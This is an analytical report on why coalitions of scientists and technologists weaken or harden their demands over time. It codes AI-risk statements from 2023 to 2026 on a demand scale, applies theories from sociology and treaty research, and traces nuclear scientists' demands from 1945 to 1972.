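# Why Technologist Advocacy Coalitions Moderate Their Demands over Time

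## Coalitions, demands and how to tell when a demand has weakened

Scientists, engineers and technology companies have joined several times to ask for limits on what they build. Physicists did so over nuclear weapons after 1945, molecular biologists over gene splicing in the 1970s, and computer scientists more recently over autonomous weapons and AI in general. Their demands often seem to weaken over time, for example from a ban to guidelines or a committee. The usual suspicion is that growth and access to government cause this. The pattern is only a hypothesis, though, and some coalitions have maintained or hardened their demands.

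In October 2025, a group that included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The operative sentence of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which now has more than 71,000 signers, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and the public strongly supports building it.

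Nine months later, employees of companies that make frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) found the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signers and stressed that they wanted preparation, not an immediate change of pace.

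Different people supported the two texts, so the apparent retreat from banning to preparing may not reflect a change of mind. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who supported the prohibition, complained that the 2026 letter was "softpedaling". Dean Ball attacked the prohibition when it appeared, as Mowshowitz recounts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, but signed the 2026 letter as an OpenAI employee. Neither man had obviously changed his position between the two texts.

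### The demand and the danger

A technologist coalition is a group of scientists, engineers, technology workers or technology firms, alone or with campaigners, that makes a joint public request about a technology. Its demand is the specific action it asks someone to take. The coalition's breadth depends on how many people support the demand and how much their interests and positions differ. Moderation is a reduction in the level, scope or legal force of what the same coalition asks for.

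The political scientist Bernard Crick, whom Craiutu and Vassilou (2021) quote, observed that people apply the word "moderate" to both means and ends. This report uses it more narrowly, for ends only. A coalition that gives up marches for meetings with officials but still asks for the same thing has changed its tactics without moderating its demands.

The strength of a demand is also separate from the severity of the danger it cites. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, alongside many of the field's best-known researchers. The 22-word statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented the signers as a historic coalition, yet they asked nobody to do anything in particular. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement,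 describes it as a statement of principles and not a call for any law, regulation or action. It therefore ranks at the bottom by strength of demand, even though it names the gravest possible danger.

Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, distinguish diagnostic framing (what is wrong and who is to blame), prognostic framing (what to do about it) and motivational framing (why people should join in). The extinction statement is nearly all diagnosis. Benford and Snow report some research in which a movement's diagnosis narrowed the range of remedies that seemed reasonable, but people who share a diagnosis can still disagree about the remedy. Their example is the American movement against the death penalty, which developed one wing that wanted abolition and another that worked to save clients one at a time. Below, "framing" without an adjective means the choice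 of which danger or value to put first when presenting a demand, such as health, national security or extinction.

### Level, scope, legal force and timing

Comparing demands across eighty years and four technologies takes some common measure. The one below is homemade, and it has six levels.

| Level | What the coalition asks for | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Prohibit | The 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence |
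| 4 | Halt for a time | The March 2023 open letter for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| 3 | Limit what may be done | A cap on the number and placement of antimissile weapons |
| 2 | Require testing or disclosure | A duty on AI companies to report what they are training |
| 1 | Prepare or study | *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 0 | Express concern only | The 2023 extinction statement |

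The levels only rank demands, so a move from 5 to 4 need not be as large as a move from 2 to 1, and an average of several scores would mean nothing. The political scientist Barbara Geddes used similar coding in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), where she scored countries from one to four on labour repression against written criteria. She conceded that experts might disagree about adjacent categories, but thought the scores at least as precise as the verbal descriptions then available. In public health, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Ethics tools for decision makers* includes a ladder of interventions that runs from doing nothing to removing choice altogether. Dawson, in *Snakes and ladders*, argues that the ladder is a poor model for thinking about policy and likely to produce bad decisions. That objection is strongest where officials use a ladder to decide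 what to do, because they then mistake the order of the rungs for an order of merit. The demand scale does not rank coalitions by merit, and a coalition at level 1 may be wiser than one at level 5.

Some texts could be coded at either of two neighbouring levels. The superintelligence prohibition includes conditions for lifting it, so it resembles a moratorium, an agreed halt that is meant to end when stated conditions are met. The Center for AI Safety called it a moratorium in its newsletter. Readers disagreed about whether the conditions softened the demand. Ball said he would have kept quiet about a flat "we shouldn't do this ever", but the "until proven safe" part worried him. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signer, had supposed that the drafters included the clause to win over people like Ball. Level 5 seems the better code because the signers chose the word "prohibition" and set no date for its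 end, but level 4 is defensible, and no conclusion should rest on a difference of one level.

A demand's level means little without its scope, which is how much of a technology it covers, whether all of it, one class of systems or experiments, or one use. The Future of Life Institute organised both the pause letter of 2023 and the prohibition statement of 2025. The later demand is higher in level but narrower in scope, so the change is not simply a hardening or a softening. The pause would have immediately stopped the training of every system above a threshold, whereas the prohibition, on Mowshowitz's reading, would not affect ordinary AI development as long as superintelligence stays out of reach.

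Demands also differ in legal force. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides this into obligation (whether the rule binds), precision (whether it defines the conduct unambiguously) and delegation (whether third parties have authority to interpret and apply it). It treats all three separately from a rule's content, because a non-binding declaration can have the same substance as a treaty. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. A coalition can therefore weaken its demand without changing its substance, by accepting a code of conduct where it used to insist on a treaty. Legal force can also increase, as it did when states adopted a binding convention in general language to protect the ozone layer in 1985 and a far more precise protocol two years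 later.

The last thing to code is timing, meaning whether the coalition wants action now or only if something happens. *Pacing the Frontier* mentions slowing down only as an option the world may need. It requests the tools today, so the code is level 1. If it had asked the government to halt development as soon as a model failed a stated test, the code would be level 4, conditional.

Two invented demands show how the parts combine. Suppose some biologists worry about vaccines that spread from animal to animal. In the first year they write, "Governments should ban, by treaty, the release of self-spreading vaccines into the wild." Three years later they write, "If such a vaccine escapes, laboratories should voluntarily suspend all work on the technology until they know why."

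| | Level | Scope | Legal force | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First demand | 5 | One use (release) | High | Now |
| Second demand | 4 | The whole technology | None | Only after an escape |

The biologists have moderated the level and legal force of their demand but widened its scope. A ban on one narrow use still scores 5 on level, because level applies only within what the demand covers. When the dimensions move in opposite directions, as they do here, the change is best described as a trade, with both sides reported.

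### What resembles moderation

Moderation is most easily confused with replacement, in which a new coalition with a weaker demand takes the place of an older one whose members have lost attention but not changed their minds. Whittier's (1997) *Political Generations, Micro-Cohorts, and the Transformation of Social Movements*, a study of the women's movement in Columbus, Ohio, from 1969 to 1992, proposes that each cohort of activists keeps a consistent collective identity, while the movement changes as new cohorts come in. If the same holds for technologists, the weaker demand is explained by who the newcomers were and why officials listened to them, since the old members never settled for less. Comparing the names on successive texts is a tedious but simple way to tell moderation from replacement. By this test, the prohibition statement and the 2026 letter are not evidence of moderation. They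 are not a clear case of replacement either, because the older coalition is still collecting signatures.

A demand can also appear to have weakened because it is addressed to someone else. Scientists might ask their colleagues to put off certain experiments, then ask a funding agency for rules, then ask a legislature to leave the matter to the agency. These requests go from a halt to limits to nothing, but a person whose opinion of the experiments never changed could sincerely make all three, because colleagues can stop and restart quickly, while a statute is slow to pass and repeal. The best comparison is between demands made to the same addressee. When that isn't possible, the account has to include the change of addressee.

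A coalition's public slogan can differ from its negotiating position. The sociologist David Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, a study of citizen campaigns on nuclear weapons, notes that movements form around demands simple enough to fit on a placard, and advises organisers to claim victory for achievements far more modest than those demands. A slogan can thus stay at level 5 for decades while the coalition's negotiators bargain at level 3. Nor does a modest settlement prove that the coalition softened, since it may have pressed its full demand to the end and received only part of it. Meyer also asks which demand a diverse coalition should be scored against. Some opponents of antiballistic missiles wanted to preserve the deterrent value of offensive weapons, while others saw the campaign as a step towards ending the arms race. The treaty that followed strictly limited the number and placement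 of such missiles, which gave the first group most of what it wanted and the second only a small part.

### Four cases and the limits of inference

The first case is the nuclear scientists, from the appeals of Manhattan Project veterans in 1945, through the Russell–Einstein manifesto of 1955 and the Pugwash conferences that began in 1957, to the arms control treaties of the following decades. The second is the molecular biologists who called in 1974 for a moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA that researchers have joined from different organisms), met at Asilomar in California in 1975, and by 1977 were fighting over a federal law. The third is the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which has sought a ban on fully autonomous weapons since 2013, for much of that time in UN talks that require consensus, so any one member can block an outcome. The fourth is the AI statements of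 2023 to 2026.

Relying on famous cases like these is a problem, which Geddes illustrates with an example from economics. Scholars had looked at five fast-growing countries, found a controlled or repressed labour force in all of them, and concluded that repression helps growth. When Geddes added the slow-growing countries, the relationship vanished, and repression accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in growth, with a slightly negative slope. It would be the same mistake to study only coalitions that softened, find that all of them had gained access to government, and blame the access. The comparison also needs coalitions that gained access and held firm, and coalitions that softened without access.

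Choosing cases for their fame is better than choosing them for their softening, but it can still produce a biased sample. Geddes points out that some cases disappear before a researcher can study them. For example, a sample of eighteenth-century states leaves out those that rivals had already conquered. Coalitions that refused every compromise may likewise have dissolved early and left no archive. Drawing cases at random would not solve the problem in so small a set, as Seawright and Gerring (2008) warn in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*. Collier and Mahoney argue in *Insights and Pitfalls* that whether a set is biased depends on how one defines the outcome and what one compares it with. Four cases can refute the claim that technologist coalitions always moderate, but they cannot establish how often it happens.

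Judging whether a weaker demand achieved more is also difficult, because it requires knowing what the stronger one would have achieved. Meyer observes that political leaders rarely credit protest for their decisions on national security, so their memoirs and interviews are weak evidence. Meyer also observes that activism changes policy, and that policy changes revive or exhaust activism. The 1963 test ban followed a large international movement against testing, but testing continued underground and the number of tests rose. Whether the ban counts as a success for the movement depends on whether its aim was to end fallout or to end the arms race, and its members disagreed about that.

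Private positions are the third gap in the record. A user of a code-sharing site saved a copy of the list of signers on the day *Pacing the Frontier* appeared (akrolsmir, 2026). It had 1,134 signers, of whom 267 were anonymous and 70 had left a public comment. Those who explained themselves, there or elsewhere, disagreed widely. One OpenAI employee wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping", while another, Leo Gao, wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Mowshowitz thinks the drafters made parts of the text ambiguous on purpose, so that people could sign without sharing a view of the risk. A joint text records what all its signers could accept, which may be well short of what most of them want. A later, weaker text may reflect only that there were more people to satisfy.

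Different kinds of evidence fill different parts of these gaps. Comparing texts shows what changed and when, but not why. Drafts and letters in archives sometimes show why, though mainly for older cases and for people who kept their papers. An observer at a negotiation may see a delegate trade a clause for support, but only in that one room. Theory suggests mechanisms to look for and cannot show whether they operated. Lobbying statistics best address the selection problem because they cover hundreds of obscure and failed campaigns, although they measure only crudely what each campaign wanted. Only experiments can isolate a cause, for instance by testing whether a radical flank, the part of a movement with the strongest demands or tactics, helps or harms the moderates. However, their subjects are mostly members of the public answering a survey, and a minister with a treaty to sign may respond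 quite differently.

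## Theories of why demands weaken or harden

Most theories of why demands change come from research on labour parties, protest movements and treaties, and need some adjustment to apply to scientists and technology firms. Several predict hardening as readily as softening. Some theories attribute the change to members revising their opinions, while others attribute it to changes in the text of the demands alone, with members' opinions staying the same.

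### Organisations, access and careers

The oldest explanation is that organisations come to protect their own survival. The German sociologist Robert Michels studied the European socialist parties and trade unions that promised equality among their members in the years before the First World War. In *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, he accepts that workers are powerless without organisation but calls organisation the source of "conservative currents". Ten thousand people cannot deliberate together, so they appoint delegates. At first they supervise the delegates closely. In the early leagues of Italian farm workers, a representative needed written authority signed by every member to open wage negotiations. But the work soon requires legal knowledge and some skill at speaking. Paid professionals replace the amateurs, and ordinary members can no longer follow the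 business well enough to control it.

This explains why leaders escape control, but not why they would ask for less. Michels needs a second step for that, which the encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of* (2018) summarises: leaders acquire an interest in the organisation's survival and growth. They may then drop a demand that frightens donors or invites a ban. If technologist coalitions work this way, their demands should soften after they hire staff and acquire budgets, and their minutes should show leaders worrying about money or membership at the time. An open letter with a website and no employees has little organisation to preserve, so if its demands softened, that would count against Michels. So would a large, well-funded organisation that kept the same demand for decades.

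In 1966 the sociologists Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash, in *Social Movement Organizations*, treated Michels's outcome as one possibility among several. They expected exclusive organisations, which ask a lot of their members and admit few, to resist the pressure to put survival first. They expected competition for supporters to change an organisation's goals as feeling in the wider movement rose and fell. Contrary to Michels, they argued that apathy among members can make an organisation more radical, because it frees leaders who are more committed to radical goals than the members are. When routine procedures replace a founder's personal authority, the core of the organisation tends to grow more conservative while radical splinter groups break away. Whether oligarchy moderates or radicalises an organisation therefore depends on whether its leaders or its members are more radical, which a researcher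 can check. A coalition that hardened its demands while its members were apathetic and its leaders were more moderate than the members would count against the theory.

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward looked outside the organisation for the pressure to moderate. Their *Poor People's Movements* (1977) covers the movements of American unemployed and industrial workers in the 1930s and the later movements for civil rights and welfare rights. They argued that poor people win concessions by disruption, and only in the unusual periods when political leaders feel vulnerable to it. During those periods, organisers try to build permanent membership organisations. Officials offer them recognition, meetings and sometimes money, and the organisers work to keep these instead of causing disruption. When the unrest fades, officials lose interest, and the organisations that survive do so by becoming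 useful to those who control resources.

This is usually called co-optation. Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, defined it as absorbing new people into an organisation's leadership to avert threats to its stability. In Selznick's account the influence ran both ways, since the local farming interests that the Authority absorbed also shaped its agricultural programme in their own favour. William Gamson, in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), used the word only for groups that won acceptance from their opponents but no new advantages for the people they represented.

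Technologist coalitions fit Piven and Cloward's account imperfectly. They seldom disrupt anything, and officials often want their expertise whether or not there is unrest. An engineer whom a ministry can't replace may be able to keep access without giving up the demand. The best evidence that a coalition traded demands for access would be a letter or diary showing that a member dropped a clause to keep a committee seat. The evidence would be stronger if colleagues with the same opinions but no seat held firm. If the coalition softened before the invitations came, officials were probably choosing people who were already moderate, and access doesn't explain the softening.

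A blunter explanation is that members acquire careers, patents or firms that a strong demand would harm. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) measure a treaty's depth by how much it changes states' behaviour compared with having no treaty. Demands also vary in depth. A company that calls for safety tests it already runs is making a level 2 demand on the demand scale that costs it nothing, while a small firm that supports the same call may be offering to double its expenses. If interests drive moderation, the members who soften should be those who have recently acquired something to lose, and they should object especially to the clauses that threaten it. If members with no stake soften just as much, the cause is more likely to be something all members experienced.

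Interests can also harden a demand when a rule would hurt a rival more than its supporters. The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances between those who profit from a rule and those who support it on moral grounds "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that both supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. Careers outside industry can create such interests too. Michels reports that of the 141 students at the German socialists' party school in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the movement, 49 found jobs in it afterwards, and 40 had to go back to manual labour. People who earn their living from a campaign may have as much reason to avoid a settlement as executives have to avoid a ban.

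### Pressure and learning

Attacks on loyalty or credibility put pressure on individual members. Charles Tilly, in *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978), defined repression broadly, as any action by another group that makes collective action harder or riskier. A physicist who could lose a security clearance, or a computer scientist who could lose a reputation for sound judgment, risks more by signing a call for prohibition than by signing a call for more research. The likely result is what the economist Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), calls preference falsification, in which people misrepresent what they want because they perceive social pressure. A gap between public and private demands that opens when the attacks begin and closes when they stop would be good evidence for this. Private letters that soften along with the public statements would be evidence against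 it, as would a demand that weakened before anyone attacked. Attacks may also backfire if they drive out the cautious members, because those who remain have already suffered the harm and can ask for more.

The most flattering explanation for a change in a coalition's demands is that its members learned something. In the introduction to a collection on international policy, Haas (1992) defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy project. Haas was mainly interested in how such people teach governments. Officials facing something as obscure as damage to the ozone layer don't know their own interests, so they turn to experts for an interpretation. If the experts then gain posts in ministries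 and international secretariats, their views become routine.

Changes in a coalition's own demand depend on its shared beliefs about cause and effect. Even without outside pressure, biologists who think an experiment could start an epidemic can be expected to ask for less if tests show that it couldn't, and for more if tests point to greater danger. One of the studies that Haas introduces, by Raymond Hopkins, traces reforms in international food aid to changes in experts' beliefs. Another, by John Ikenberry, shows a limit to the influence of such beliefs, since agreement among economists shaped the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War only in areas away from political conflict.

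If learning explains why a demand weakens, members should revise their opinions in the same direction after the same evidence, whether or not they have government access, and whether they have companies or only a university post. They should also be able to say what the evidence was. If only the people with something to gain were persuaded, that counts against learning, though not decisively, because people can sincerely come to believe what suits them. If the demand weakens while members' estimates of the danger stay the same, learning about the danger cannot be the reason.

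Many technologist coalitions are not epistemic communities in Haas's sense. The signers of the 2025 superintelligence statement, who ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, plainly had no common standards for judging evidence. Even the specialists may be less united than they look from outside. Adler (1992) found that the American arms control community was several factions that shared some ground against their rivals. Such a community can change its demand simply because a different faction becomes dominant. The later literature is little help in judging how common learning is, because most of it consists of single-case studies focused narrowly on groups of scientists, as Cross (2013) complains in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*.

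### The least willing necessary member

A demand can also weaken without anyone changing their mind, being threatened or being bought. In a 1980 book on the fisheries of the North-East Atlantic, the political scientist Arild Underdal argued that when states can act only by agreement, and consider a measure only on its own merits, their joint action will be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". According to Hovi and Sprinz's *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, this law assumes that every state must consent, and that each calculates the consequences and cares only about its own gains and losses. The condition about merits matters because side-payments or political pressure can sometimes move a reluctant state. Underdal later added that only indispensable parties have a real veto. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, entered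 into force even though the United States had repudiated it.

For an open letter, that amendment explains most of what happens. People who dislike the text don't sign, so the drafters have to decide whose signatures they need, and that decision sets the demand. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people each have a limit on how strong a demand they will sign, and the limits are spread evenly from 0 to 10. (These strengths are not levels on the demand scale, which can't be multiplied.) A demand of strength 4 gets 600 signatures, and a demand of strength 7 gets 300. If the drafters want to maximise strength times signatures, they should choose 5, which gets 500 signatures and scores 2,500.

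Now suppose 20 company heads could also sign. Each counts as much as 50 ordinary signers, and none will sign anything above strength 3. At strength 3, the letter gets 700 ordinary signers plus the equivalent of 1,000 more, so it scores 5,100. Every stronger demand scores far lower, so the best demand falls from 5 to 3. Then an accident raises everyone's limit by 2. The company heads and 700 ordinary signers will now sign a demand of strength 5, and the best demand goes back up.

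| Situation | Best strength | Signatures, weighted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signers only | 5 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 20 company heads available | 3 | 1,700 | 5,100 |
| Accident raises every limit by 2 | 5 | 1,700 | 8,500 |
| Accident raises only the ordinary signers' limits by 2 | 3 | 1,900 | 5,700 |

So one mechanism predicts both softening and hardening. In the first step, nobody's opinion changes. The 500 people who would have signed a 5 sign a 3 instead, and a reader who compared the two texts would wrongly conclude that they had lost their nerve. In the last row, if the accident alarms the public but not the company heads, the letter gains 200 signatures and the demand stays the same. The demand hardens when opinion changes among the members the drafters think they need.

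The result also depends on how many ordinary names each company head counts for. If the number were six instead of 50, the drafters would do better to ignore the company heads and keep the demand at 5. At seven, lowering it to 3 becomes barely worthwhile. A coalition's belief about what impresses a minister, possibly a mistaken one, can therefore decide its demand.

The model's score, strength multiplied by signatures, is arbitrary, and a coalition that cared more about strength might choose differently. If the drafters squared the strength before multiplying, a letter that included the company heads would score 15,300, only slightly more than the score of about 14,800 for a stronger letter without them. The model also assumes that people will sign anything weaker than their limit. If they refused texts more than 4 points below it, the best letter for the ordinary signers alone would have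 a strength of 6, and the drop to 3 would lose the 300 strictest people, who might well start a rival group. The model assumes that stated limits are honest, although a company head who would sign a 4 does better by insisting on 3. It omits the possibility that company names make a letter less credible to some readers, and that one prominent signer attracts others. Most importantly, it does not include a government, so it cannot show whether a weaker demand with more support is more likely to become law.

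Once a coalition or conference has formal rules, the order of votes also affects the outcome. Hovi and Sprinz imagine two parties who must agree unanimously. One wants a strong programme and the other a weak one, but both prefer either programme to nothing. If they vote on the strong programme first, the reluctant party vetoes it, knowing that the keen party will then accept the weak one. If they vote on the weak programme first, the keen party can veto it, knowing that the reluctant party will then accept the strong one. A reluctant party may also give way when it finds itself alone, as the British government did over a European directive on pollution from large combustion plants.

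A unanimity rule can even preserve a strong demand. In 1990 any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council could have vetoed sanctions on Iraq, but once the sanctions were in force, any of them could veto their removal. Hovi and Sprinz point out that this shifted control from the sceptics of sanctions to the enthusiasts. By the same reasoning, a coalition whose founding platform includes a ban should find it hard to moderate if every member must consent to amendments. Drafts in which a clause disappears after a particular member objects to it, while the other members' private views stay the same, would support Underdal's law. A demand that weakened with no new members, or a final text that an indispensable member had opposed to the end, would be evidence of another cause.

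### Breadth against depth in treaties

Treaty theorists have debated a larger version of the same problem: whether an agreement with more members must require less of each. Downs and colleagues raised it in 1996 while challenging the reassuring finding that states mostly obey treaties even without enforcement. They drew a comparison with a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts and concludes that orchestras don't need rehearsals, without noticing that the under-rehearsed orchestra has switched to easier music. States may likewise comply because the treaties they sign require little of them. In their model, deeper tariff cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the treaty's benefits, so deeper agreements need heavier punishments.

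One remedy they considered was to keep out the states most likely to cheat, so that the rest could set and enforce a higher standard. They thought this might explain why many deeply cooperative bodies are small. But they said they did not know whether states must choose between tackling a problem and building a community. Two years later, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that states could greatly ease this trade-off by admitting members in sequence, and tested the idea on the European Union and twenty environmental bodies.

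Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replied that the trade-off comes from the model's assumption that every member faces the same limit. For example, eleven states might vote on a single pollution limit, ranked from the one that would allow the least pollution to the one that would allow the most. If all eleven join, the sixth state's preference sets the limit, but if only the first five join, the third state's preference does, and the limit is stricter. Treaties, however, often set different obligations for different members. The Kyoto Protocol gave its members different emission targets, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did not require all its members to reach the same level of consumption of ozone-depleting substances.

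Gilligan therefore modelled a negotiation in which one state proposes a separate limit for each member and offers each just enough to make it sign and comply. In a numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the four cleaner states lowers the total to about 3.5. A treaty that includes the heavy polluter lowers it to about 2.2, and three of the four cleaner states now emit 0.11 units each instead of 0.33. The polluter's cuts make these three better off, so the proposer can ask more of them and they will still accept. The proposer allows itself slightly higher emissions than before, but not nearly enough to cancel the gain.

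The polluter in this example would be better off outside the treaty, benefiting from everyone else's cuts. It joins only because, in the model, any invited state can block the whole agreement by refusing. Gilligan concedes that this is a limitation, since real treaties usually enter into force without every relevant state. The result is still a serious objection to the claim that broader agreements are always shallower, because it identifies the condition that creates the trade-off.

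An open letter meets that condition almost perfectly because everyone signs the same text. A coalition could avoid it by asking for different things from different parties, such as strict limits for the largest developers and only disclosure from small ones. That would help much more when members disagree about their own burdens than when they disagree about what the world should do. Two signers who differ over whether anyone should build superintelligence can't settle the matter by accepting separate obligations, and Gilligan's model doesn't include this kind of disagreement.

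Evidence from actual treaties does not clearly support either side. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues compared more than 200 global environmental treaties and found that fewer countries ratified those with specific obligations. Monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference, while financial or technical assistance and procedures for settling disputes attracted more members. On this evidence, a coalition that needs wider support should consider offering assistance before it gives up on inspections. However, Bernauer and colleagues could study only treaties that governments had finished negotiating, and they accept that the hardest problems may never reach that stage.

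The stage of the negotiation may also matter. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups of states face the trade-off in their first agreement, when their preferences differ most, but not in later ones. Where the trade-off does exist, accepting it can be sensible. In Finus and Maus's game-theoretic model in *Modesty May Pay*, countries that settle for modest pollution cuts can attract more members and end up with a more successful treaty, although still short of the best possible outcome. Unlike the letter-writing example, this model gives a reason to moderate based on what the agreement achieves rather than how many people support it.

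### Radicals and moderates

The last explanation extends beyond a single coalition to how radical groups affect more moderate ones. In *Radical Flank Effects*, the sociologist Herbert Haines defines these effects as the harm or benefit that radical groups' actions bring to moderate groups' reputation and effectiveness through the reactions of third parties. Haines's 1988 book examined whether black radicals had hurt the moderates in the American civil rights movement. According to Morgan's 1990 review, *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, the book tracked civil rights organisations' income from outside sources such as churches, unions, foundations, corporations and government, and challenged the popular view that the radicals did more harm than good.

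Radicals can help moderates by frightening officials into dealing with someone more reasonable, or by giving moderates someone to disown. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) cite a study of the Texas women's movement in which moderates gained a hearing from political elites by publicly distancing themselves from radicals. Radicals could just as plausibly hurt moderates, if officials treat both groups as one and refuse to deal with either. Statistical studies and experiments have tried to establish whether help or harm is more common.

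Haines defines "radical" and "moderate" by how legitimate a group's aims, rhetoric and tactics seem to outsiders. A coalition can therefore come to look moderate without changing its demand, because a stricter group has appeared beside it. A historian who relied on what officials said about the coalition would then wrongly conclude that it had softened its demand.

If radicals and moderates are dividing the work, the demands in a field should spread out instead of all becoming weaker. In the letter-writing example, the 500 people willing to sign a 5 could publish their own text while the company heads took a 3 to the minister, and some people might sign both. Evidence for such a division would include contact between the two groups, or officials saying they met the moderates because of the radicals. If the strict text and its supporters disappeared once the mild one was published, there was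 little or no division of work, and one of the other explanations has to account for the change. The survival of both texts would not prove that anyone planned it, because Zald and Ash's splinter groups would also produce two such texts. Only the writers' correspondence would show whether the two groups were still talking to each other.

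## Nuclear scientists: from abolishing war to managing the arms race

Much of the nuclear scientists' correspondence survives. Historians can follow one loose network from 1945, when its members wanted to take atomic bombs out of national hands, to 1972, when they welcomed a treaty that limited only defences against these weapons. Some of its leaders wrote letters explaining why the group should ask for less.

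### The demands in order

Nuclear scientists made their largest demands first. In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, including Leo Szilard and Eugene Rabinowitch, told the US government that dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would make international control of atomic weapons harder to negotiate. After the war, veterans of the project founded what became the Federation of American Scientists and campaigned for international control. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer contributed much to the most detailed plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946. The report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, while nations did only atomic work that could not quickly lead to a bomb. Later that year the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Albert Einstein chaired, declared that the only solution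 was international control and, ultimately, the elimination of war. Einstein also argued for a world government.

This demand is level 5 on the demand scale, and it covered all atomic weapons and much of the civilian industry. It also had more legal force than almost any later demand, because the authority would have owned and managed the plants as well as inspecting them. The negotiations failed within a year. The United States meant to keep its bombs until the controls worked, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first.

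*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) followed American hydrogen bomb tests that had spread fallout across the Pacific. Its eleven signers asked whether mankind would "renounce war". They thought a ban on modern weapons would not be enough, since both sides would start making bombs again as soon as a war broke out. They said they would welcome an agreement to give up nuclear weapons, "though only as a first step". The resolution at the end is much milder, and a government could accept it while keeping all its bombs. It urges governments to admit that a world war cannot further their purposes, and to find "peaceful means" of settling disputes. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe the signers as also calling for an end to nuclear tests, but the text contains no such request.

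Even with only eleven signatories, the Manifesto needed footnotes to secure agreement. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist, renounced war only "as a means of settling differences between States", which seems to leave room for revolutions. The American geneticist Hermann Muller insisted that any disarmament should reduce all armaments in balance. Joliot-Curie also won a larger addition, the Manifesto's call for a conference of scientists. Geoffrey Roberts shows in Kraft and Sachse's volume that it was included at Joliot-Curie's insistence, and that neither Einstein nor Bertrand Russell, the philosopher who led the project, was behind it.

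That conference met in July 1957 in the Nova Scotia village of Pugwash, which gave its name to the series that followed. In the *Statement of International Meeting of Scientists at Pugwash, Canada* (1957), the participants kept the old aim that war must be "finally eliminated, not merely regulated by limiting the weapons". But they expected trust between the powers to grow "from small beginnings", so they thought even narrow agreements could be valuable. A committee report that the Pugwash Conference (1957) released as an appendix gave a technical reason for this caution, which was that atomic armament had gone so far that a fully reliable control system "appears to be no longer possible". The committee proposed adding partial controls step by step, and thought that a prompt suspension of bomb tests "could be a good first step". In two years the proposed first step had shrunk from giving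 up nuclear weapons to suspending tests. Szilard attended but refused to sign the statement, complaining in a letter that it advocated an end to tests in a "somewhat misleading, even though very meek, fashion".

One of the conference papers, *Disarmament* (1957), made a mathematical case for small steps. The chance of nuclear war before permanent peace depends on how high the risk is and how long it lasts (more exactly, on the integral of the risk over that period). A policy can therefore help by lowering the risk or by bringing peace sooner, but these aims can conflict. In an invented example, a 2 per cent annual risk over 50 years gives about a 64 per cent chance of war. Arms control that halved the annual risk would lower this to about 40 per cent, but if it also made the arms race tolerable enough to last 100 years, the chance would return to about 63 per cent. People who preferred disarmament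 to arms control often worried about something like this, and nobody had the data to settle the question.

The third conference, in Austria in September 1958, produced the Vienna Declaration, which Russell (1959) sent to many thousands of scientists for comment. The participants now hoped for an agreement on "the cessation of all nuclear weapon tests", a stronger demand than a year earlier, when they had mentioned only a suspension. They still wanted to eliminate all wars, including local ones, but said far-reaching nuclear disarmament would have to wait for a "climate of mutual trust, which does not now exist".

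Working groups became a routine part of the conferences in 1961, and the requests became more specific. According to Pugwash (1966), the 1961 conference divided into two groups on Europe and two on disarmament, one of which discussed a controlled freeze of nuclear weapons in Europe. Pugwash welcomed the 1963 treaty banning all but underground tests, but did not consider it sufficient. A speaker whose address appears in the newsletter of Pugwash (1967) listed an end to underground tests among the urgent measures. Pugwash also focused on missile defence. The 1972 treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defensive sites each, with at most 100 interceptors per site.

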